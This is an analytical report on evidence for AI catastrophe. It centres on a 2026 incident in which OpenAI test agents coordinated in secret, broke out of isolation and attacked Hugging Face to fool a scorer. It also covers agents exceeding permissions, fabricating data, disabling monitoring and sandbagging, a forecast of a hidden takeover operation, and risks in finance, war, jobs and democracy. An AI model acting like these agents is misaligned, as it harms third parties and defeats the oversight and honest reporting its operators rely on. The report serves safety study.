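An AI system might perform worse in a test than it can, either because the testers did not get the best out of it or because it deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Nuclear engineers never had this problem with valves. Hidden ability could make risk models all underestimate the danger together, because they all start from test scores, much as a single tsunami at Fukushima disabled backup generators that were supposed to protect several reactors. Murray and colleagues think that if a model included the probability of hidden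 ability, it would outweigh every other input.

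## Incidents and near misses in systems already in use

Risk models need data on how AI systems behave when nobody has planned the outcome, and incidents provide some. The best-documented incident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began as a test of hacking ability and spread to another company's computers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack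 on Hugging Face.

The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents in the test, but those that found the message board mostly went along with the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped for this reason, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

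The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports said they wanted to steal the answers, but METR found that the agents already had them. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the required proof for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check that they had obtained the proof by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

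OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. In both accounts, very hard tasks played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

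The damage was modest. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied into a public dataset. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Agents also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known losses are far below the $100 billion threshold for a major harm event.

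OpenAI was slow to respond. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and found three days later that its own agents were responsible for the attack. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, all before OpenAI noticed.

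### What remains disputed

Outsiders disagree about how independent METR's investigation was. OpenAI did not pay for it, but OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed to only seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report notes. METR also acknowledges that it worried the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and says this affected its drafting but not its findings.

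Some commenters on the report's LessWrong edition were much harsher. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data.

The investigation's limited scope matters more for predictions of catastrophe. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine the following week, when agents took over the OpenAI cluster, and could not run experiments on the unreleased model mainly responsible. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

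The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol itself. In one case highlighted by a LessWrong commenter, the AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no evidence that this was deliberate, but an AI reader that tends to excuse such behaviour would make the incident look milder than it was.

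Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed that OpenAI's normal safeguards would have prevented the attack, and METR's agreement excluded safeguards. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after the attack, when it already knew what behaviour to look for.

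### Other agent incidents

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving models by mid-October 2026. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical but went ahead. In another, an agent found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and used them to make an unauthorised payment. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

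The grading of the hospital case suggests how such habits could form. The automatic grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program misses successful cheating, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely.

Other cases look more like poor office work than loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that was asked for earnings figures and used access keys without permission to look for them. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up. Another model uploaded a file to the internet so it would have a source to cite.

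In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The delays were more alarming than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

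| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff in Canberra notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

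The developer took nearly two months to notice the agent's behavior, which is a warning that monitoring could also miss an agent that meant to do damage. But such an agent might have set off alarms that this one did not, so the delay is not an estimate of how long an attack could last.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents from several companies knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. METR found no case among them in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. In October, however, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

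### Software flaws and the PHP emergency

Agents that break into computers on their own are still rare compared with people who use AI to look for security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

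Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, the number has roughly doubled along with the total. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025. However, nearly all the flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and finding a flaw is the first step towards fixing it. Neither the share nor the number measures damage, since an exploited flaw could affect one company or a million.

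Repairs are lagging behind the discovery of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, although some maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger doesn't record.

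Attackers may also be getting faster. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, as saying that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The figure can apply only to the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit, but it would leave defenders little time to fix them.

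Researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and word got out before the repairs were ready. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), PHP's developers published emergency fixes on 21 October. Many people expected attackers with AI to strike before website owners could install them. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

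Five days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. The attacks show that the flaws were real and that people were trying to use them. The lack of mass attacks is harder to interpret, because website owners acted on the warning. As with the year-2000 bug, the most informative evidence would come from sites whose owners did nothing.

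### What incident databases count

The meaning of an AI incident total depends on what its compilers count, though journalists and researchers often cite rising totals as a sign of growing danger. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports and has human editors, lists the break-in as incident 1604. That entry groups 12 reports but counts as one incident, as would an entry about a single misleading chatbot answer. This kind of total doesn't measure how many agents were involved or how much damage was done.

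The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news stories into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an incident entry based on developers' reports that a model had deleted their work without permission. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a hazard entry based on a company's prediction about systems it had not yet released. Using a rising number of hazards to support such predictions would be partly circular, because the count includes the predictions themselves.

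Even a consistent count can rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. If use of AI doubled over the same period, incidents fell by 22% relative to use. The database also relies on news reports, and journalists write more about AI misbehaviour when readers are interested in it.

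OpenAI's cases show how much the record of known incidents depends on who looks for them. Most of the 19 date from May and June, but OpenAI published them between July and October, after searching the records of billions of past runs. A chart of these cases would show a surge in the autumn if plotted by publication date, or in late spring if plotted by date of occurrence. Neither chart would measure how often agents misbehave, and Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI warned against using its reports to do so. The article also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

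METR's catalogue has a similar problem. Of its 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for more incidents because it published more detail, though its models could also be worse behaved. A company that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

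Measuring an incident rate requires a denominator, such as a million hours of agent work, and a reporting rule that every company has to follow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to make companies report breaches and other harms within a fixed time. If the rule works, the number of known incidents will rise at first, even if AI systems are becoming safer.

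### The arithmetic of absence

People who doubt the warnings often point out that no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The strength of this evidence can be calculated. If events above some threshold occur at random at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). This chance is 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate, meaning the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no events, is about 3/*T*.

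Widespread use of chatbots began about four years ago, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If no event above the threshold has occurred since then, the upper bound is 3/4, or 0.75 events a year. That rate would mean a 53% chance of at least one event in any given year. Four quiet years therefore rule out only the most extreme warnings:

| Yearly chance of an event | Chance of four quiet years |
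|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 4% | 85% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 6% |

The 4% row roughly matches what the median expert on the LEAP panel implied for a major harm event. The record so far should not surprise anyone who believes that figure. Someone who initially gave equal odds to rates of 1% and 10% a year should now put about 59% on the lower rate. It would take about 300 years without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1% a year.

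The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, which is implausible for AI. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. If it was *r* in the first year, the rates over four years add up to *r* + 2*r* + 4*r* + 8*r*, or 15*r*. Setting this equal to 3 gives an *r* of 0.2, so the upper bound is 1.6 events for the fourth year, more than twice the bound for a constant rate, and 3.2 for the fifth. Better safeguards could equally make the rate fall, and we can't tell from the years without an event whether it is rising or falling.

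A record without disasters is much more informative when there have been many separate chances for something to go wrong. If airlines completed 35 million flights in a year without a fatal crash, the same arithmetic would put the risk at no more than about one crash in 12 million flights. AI agents have already completed billions of runs, but these don't justify an even tighter limit because they are not separate in the way flights are. Hundreds of agents joined the same attack in July, and a dangerous flaw in one model is present in every copy of it.

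### When small incidents predict large ones

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so researchers can count smaller events instead. This works if large accidents begin the same way as small ones and differ mainly in how far they progress.

Aviation is the model case for learning from near misses. In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died. The near miss was a good predictor of the crash because everything up to the last moments was the same. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA still runs, so that pilots could report near misses without fear of punishment.

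In industry, minor accidents have sometimes been a poor guide to major ones. In 1931 the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. That is reasonable when both have the same cause, but explosions at oil refineries have little to do with how often workers trip or cut their hands. BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its Texas City refinery was safe before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel later called this a mistake.

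The number of small AI incidents is, by itself, a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that invents a source and an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may each count as one incident, but fixing invented sources would do little to prevent break-ins. Comparing the steps in an incident with the steps a catastrophe would require is more useful.

The break-in at Hugging Face was itself a larger event that smaller ones had foreshadowed. Agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May and gained internet access on 26 May, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of a shared service caused it to fail. They entered Hugging Face's production systems a week later. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Near misses were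 informative here because the same models were doing the same things with progressively more access. It doesn't follow that the next stage would be a lasting loss of control, which would need steps the agents did not take:

| Step towards a lasting loss of control | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue something their operators do not want | Yes, as a way to pass the test they had been set |
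| They get past security barriers | Yes, at OpenAI and at Hugging Face |
| They combine their efforts | Yes, though they often got in one another's way |
| They hide their actions from people | Rarely; nearly all the concealment was aimed at the automatic scorer |
| They keep operating when people try hard to stop them | Not seen |
| They gain control over resources that people depend on | Not seen beyond computers and credentials |

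### Precursor or engineering failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the incident a precursor. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that it feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or reading an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents worked for days on shared projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

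Cotra thinks that another increase of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company gave them more and more of its work. She points out that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but could easily have hidden if they had been concerned about people rather than a scorer.

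"More than halfway" describes how similar the incident looks to a takeover. It is weak evidence of how likely the remaining steps are, since they may include most of the difficulty. Cotra's six-month forecast is more useful because it concerns the next step and can be checked around the end of February 2027, although a hidden operation that succeeded might not be discovered by then.

Others see a failure of ordinary engineering. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws lessons security staff have known for years, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and keeping track of credentials. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not the methods. A LessWrong commenter blames the test, arguing that a set of hacking tasks with so many impossible ones was almost designed to produce cheating. A reader of Cotra's essay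 suggests that talk of rogue agents may be unnecessary, since hiding information and influencing the evaluator can be useful ways to complete a task.

The last explanation is plausible but less comforting than it sounds, because it fits Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any objective. In July, agents trying to pass a test sought access to other people's computers.

If the engineering explanation is right, better containment should work, but the record here is mixed. After the failure on 4 July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. On the day it finished, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. The people in charge did not know how the agents had been communicating, so the repair was not a fair test of containment. But OpenAI had tested the original barriers and believed they worked, and the agents still got past them through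 previously unknown flaws. Such surprises will become more common as models get better at finding flaws.

Since July, OpenAI has blocked internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. If this was mainly an engineering failure, the number of serious incidents per hour of agent work should now fall sharply. Few of the cases published by mid-October happened after these changes, but OpenAI took two to three months to discover many of the earlier ones, so incidents from the autumn might not be discovered until early 2027.

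## Harm in which AI is one cause among several

METR could connect the Hugging Face break-in to particular agents because the agents left behind tens of thousands of messages and files. A bank run, a war or a generation's poor job prospects leaves no such record. AI's contribution to such harm is the difference between what happens and what would have happened with less AI or none. Every claim about that difference depends on an estimate of the alternative, which nobody can observe.

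### The world without AI

In the survey that covered major harm events, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much cybercrime victims would report losing to the FBI each year. The median expert gave these answers, in billions of dollars:

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 | 6 |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 | 24 |

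The $24 billion difference in 2031 is the expected effect of faster AI progress. AI's total effect is probably larger, because even in the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant that fraudsters can use. The institute did not ask what losses would have been if AI had stopped improving in 2022, but if the figure were $36 billion, AI would account for $10 billion in the slow scenario and $34 billion in the rapid one.

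Even the $24 billion may not be purely an effect of AI. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, but the forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion between scenarios, and later progress can't cause fraud in 2026. The experts, who answered in May and June 2026, probably took rapid progress as a sign that AI was already advancing quickly. A world where AI advances quickly may also differ in other ways, such as how much business people do online.

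The choice of baseline can even reverse the answer. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. Two more doublings would bring them to about $84 billion in 2031, which is more than the experts expect with rapid progress. Someone who treated that trend as what would happen without AI would conclude that AI will save Americans $14 billion a year. That conclusion is unjustified because AI may have caused some of the recent growth, but many estimates of AI's effects use arithmetic that is no better.

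The same problem affects each of the four routes below, though the evidence for them differs in kind:

| Route | How AI could add to the harm | What the case mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Many systems sell assets or move deposits at the same moment | Precedents from before modern AI |
| Military decisions | Leaders have less time and get more aggressive advice | Precedents and simulated crises |
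| Employment | Employers need fewer people | Measured changes with a disputed cause |
| Power and democracy | Governments and owners depend less on everyone else | Argument, with a loose precedent in oil states |

### Finance

Suppose 100 investment funds each have a 5% chance of selling a certain bond each day. If they decide independently, five sell on an average day, and the chance that 20 or more sell on the same day is about one in ten million. If all 100 follow the same model, the average is still five, but on one day in 20 they all sell at once and the price collapses. A regulator who inspected the funds one at a time would not notice the problem, because each fund's chance of selling is still 5%.

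In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20 countries, warned that herd-like behaviour could result if too many institutions used the same AI models and specialised hardware (Insurance Journal, 2025). British firms do share suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest providers of AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms described with such providers, and the three largest cloud and computing companies for 79%. These figures show only that the conditions for herding exist, because two banks that use the same model with different data and instructions may trade differently.

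The main counter-evidence is that few firms let AI make such decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the shares of firms using agents at each level of independence:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

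Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or make other high-impact decisions, even counting planned deployments. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings come from 105 firms, so each percentage point is about one firm. But a count of firms can understate the danger, because one very large bank can move a market. The ten largest respondents ran 62% of the AI systems that firms rated most important.

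The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) likewise reported in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. The committee worries that, in future, agents that do exactly what their owners want could still respond to the same news in the same way, moving deposits and investments so fast that firms and regulators have little time to react. Having a person approve each action would slow the agents down, but Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said this is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

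The usual precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. An American investment company used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them with each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Then an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

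The crash shows that automated systems can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about herding, because the programs followed simple and different rules. A closer precedent came in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar mathematical strategies lost heavily within days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one fund's hurried sale of its holdings had pushed down the prices of what the others held. The stock market as a whole hardly moved. Neither episode did lasting damage to the wider economy.

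Bank runs may be the more serious concern. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. Runs are already fast without agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a day. Most were companies with far more in their accounts than the government insured. Agents could make millions of small savers just as quick to withdraw, but insured savers have much less reason to.

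CNA also reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for a Federal Reserve report named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. They were worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure provides little evidence about herding. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, put cyberattacks first in a letter to G20 ministers in August, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026).

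A crash in the shares of AI companies could do harm without an AI system doing anything, just as railway shares ruined Victorian investors even though the trains worked. AI shares fell sharply in July 2026 and again after the US elections in November. Both times, investors who had borrowed to buy them made the fall worse by selling. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that the July fall did not spread to core markets, and the Bank described the spillovers in November as limited. The next fall could spread further because AI companies are borrowing more. The largest builders of data centres are set to issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, around 8% of the world's investment-grade total.

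### Military decisions

AI can make a war more likely without causing the original dispute. It can analyse intelligence and suggest targets much faster than human staff. If one side in a crisis decides faster, the other has less time to check whether an attack is real and more reason to hand its own decisions to machines.

Errors by automated systems have brought countries close to disaster before. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. The case supports both sides of the argument, since a machine made a dangerous mistake and a person with a few minutes to think caught it. Whether AI makes such a crisis more dangerous depends on whether it shortens the time people have to assess a warning or helps them use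 that time well.

Researchers can't experiment on real crises, so they put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 turns, choosing each turn from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare, and most common with a model that had not been through the usual safety training.

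Newer models were no less aggressive in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three recent models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or met its opponent's demands.

The 95% figure comes from simulated games, so it doesn't estimate how often AI would start a nuclear war. Players of a game can treat nuclear weapons as one more move, and researchers have reason to design games that produce conflict, because they would learn little from one in which both sides only talked. Small changes in the rules also affected the results. One model that was restrained in open-ended games became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Without people playing the same game for comparison,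 nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the scenario.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with players simulated by AI models in another scenario, an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in many individual actions, and the differences depended on the model and its instructions. Telling the models that a player was a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that the models imitated people poorly.

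All three studies let a model make the decisions, but armed forces are more likely to use AI for advice. The effect then depends on how often people follow bad advice. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a simpler version of this problem by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without a recommendation from an AI. People with no experience of AI slightly distrusted it, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most about AI. An experiment that randomly gave military officers AI advice during a simulated crisis would test the warning more directly, much as Active Site's trial did for biology.

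In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement rules out the situation in Payne's games, but it doesn't cover an AI system giving a president a false warning of incoming missiles.

### Employment

Employment is the only one of the four routes where researchers have extensive data on what has already happened, but they disagree about what the data mean.

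*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main studies. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of other workers since generative AI became widespread. A relative fall can occur even when a group's employment stays flat, if other workers' employment grows. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which is consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

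A study of Danish workers found a similar decline among the young, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, which counts against the claim that AI caused it. Another study found that the mix of occupations in the economy had been broadly stable. The timing of the decline doesn't show whether AI was the cause, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the fastest rise in US interest rates for four decades. Higher borrowing costs also make companies hire fewer beginners, especially in technology.

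Employers' accounts are consistent with a modest effect. Orrick's *Fed’s Barr discusses AI adoption by banks and its risks* (2025) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which firms reported few layoffs and planned to retrain their workers, though some had slowed their hiring. Layoff counts don't include people who never get a first job, so harm from slower hiring is easy to miss.

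Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. If AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects the share of American adults who have a job or want one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. About half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. Most of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages. Attributing the whole fall to AI would therefore roughly double its estimated effect.

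The economists gave this rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average, and they expected it to bring faster growth, 3.5% a year in the late 2040s compared with 2.5% in their main forecast. The faster growth makes it hard to judge how catastrophic the job losses would be. At an illustrative $50,000 each, 10 million lost jobs would mean $500 billion a year in lost wages, five times the $100 billion threshold for a major harm event, but the country would be richer overall. Some people might be glad to stop working. But the economists also expected the wealthiest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, so many people without work might own little of what replaced them.

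Only about 3% of the economists and AI specialists the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but they could not adjust for the opinions of people who didn't respond. A more basic problem is that better forecasts of AI progress won't resolve the dispute, because the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it would arrive.

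### Concentrated power and weakened democracy

Some writers fear that people without economically useful work would lose political influence as well as wages. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning a coup.

They start from the observation that a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. These people can strike, leave or refuse orders, which gives institutions a reason to treat them tolerably even when the law is weak. If AI did most of the work, including policing and administration, these threats would lose their force. Competition would push institutions to replace people, since any institution that kept people out of loyalty would fall behind. The changes would also reinforce one another. For example, companies that needed few workers could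 spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that drew its revenue from those companies would have reason to listen.

*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot project to score countries by their vulnerability, also begins its list of dangers with governments depending less on income tax if AI replaces workers on a large scale. The score can show which countries have weak defences, but not whether AI will threaten democracy there.

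Oil-rich states are a partial precedent because a government funded by oil needs few taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that rising oil and mineral income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This record suggests that established institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers, which is reassuring for rich democracies. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that doesn't need human soldiers or police, and oil states still need both.

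Pensioners are the best everyday counterexample to the argument for disempowerment. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Those who defend the argument have to explain why votes would stop counting. They can reply that votes count only while officials and soldiers are willing to enforce the result, and that machines might obey whoever controls them. The disagreement is therefore about whether laws made when rulers needed people would still bind rulers who did not, and no data bear directly on that question.

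The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast something more measurable, the number of the world's ten largest economies that will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) would have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

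These numbers are very high. If each of the eight countries had the same independent chance of becoming authoritarian, that chance would have to be about 12% to produce the 25%, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one became authoritarian. The index scores countries out of ten and labels those at 4 or below authoritarian. The United States scored 7.85 in the 2024 edition. Russia became authoritarian by this measure in 2011, but it had scored about 5 in 2006, so its score dropped much less than the American score would have to.

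Experts who gave high figures argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. This is plausible, and governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship, but no study has measured how much such use of AI raises the chance that a large democracy fails. The 25% is best read as a sign that informed people are worried. Saeri and colleagues found similar worry among their experts, who thought five risks, including the concentration of power, were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe even with practical safeguards.

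### Why slow harm is hard to predict and easy to miss

Gradual harm can cross a threshold without anyone noticing. If the gap between the two cybercrime forecasts widens steadily between the dates in the table, rapid AI progress would add about $95 billion in losses from 2026 to 2031. That is close to the $100 billion threshold, but it would come from many separate frauds rather than a single catastrophic event. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, gives the FBI's figures for 2024 as 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses, an average of about $19,000 per complaint.

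The decline in work that the economists forecast would be just as hard to detect in the short run. If AI lowers labor force participation by 3.5 percentage points over 24 years, the average decline is about 0.15 points a year. The official US rate, published monthly, often moves that much for temporary reasons.

Interacting causes make it even harder to say how much harm AI caused. Suppose a country loses $10 billion a year to fraud. AI alone would raise the total to $14 billion, and instant bank transfers alone would raise it to $16 billion. Both together would raise it to $30 billion, because the stolen money is gone before victims of convincing AI fakes can react. AI seems to add $4 billion if it comes before instant transfers and $14 billion if it comes after them. Both figures are correct, so an AI company could cite the first and a bank could cite the second to play down its own role.

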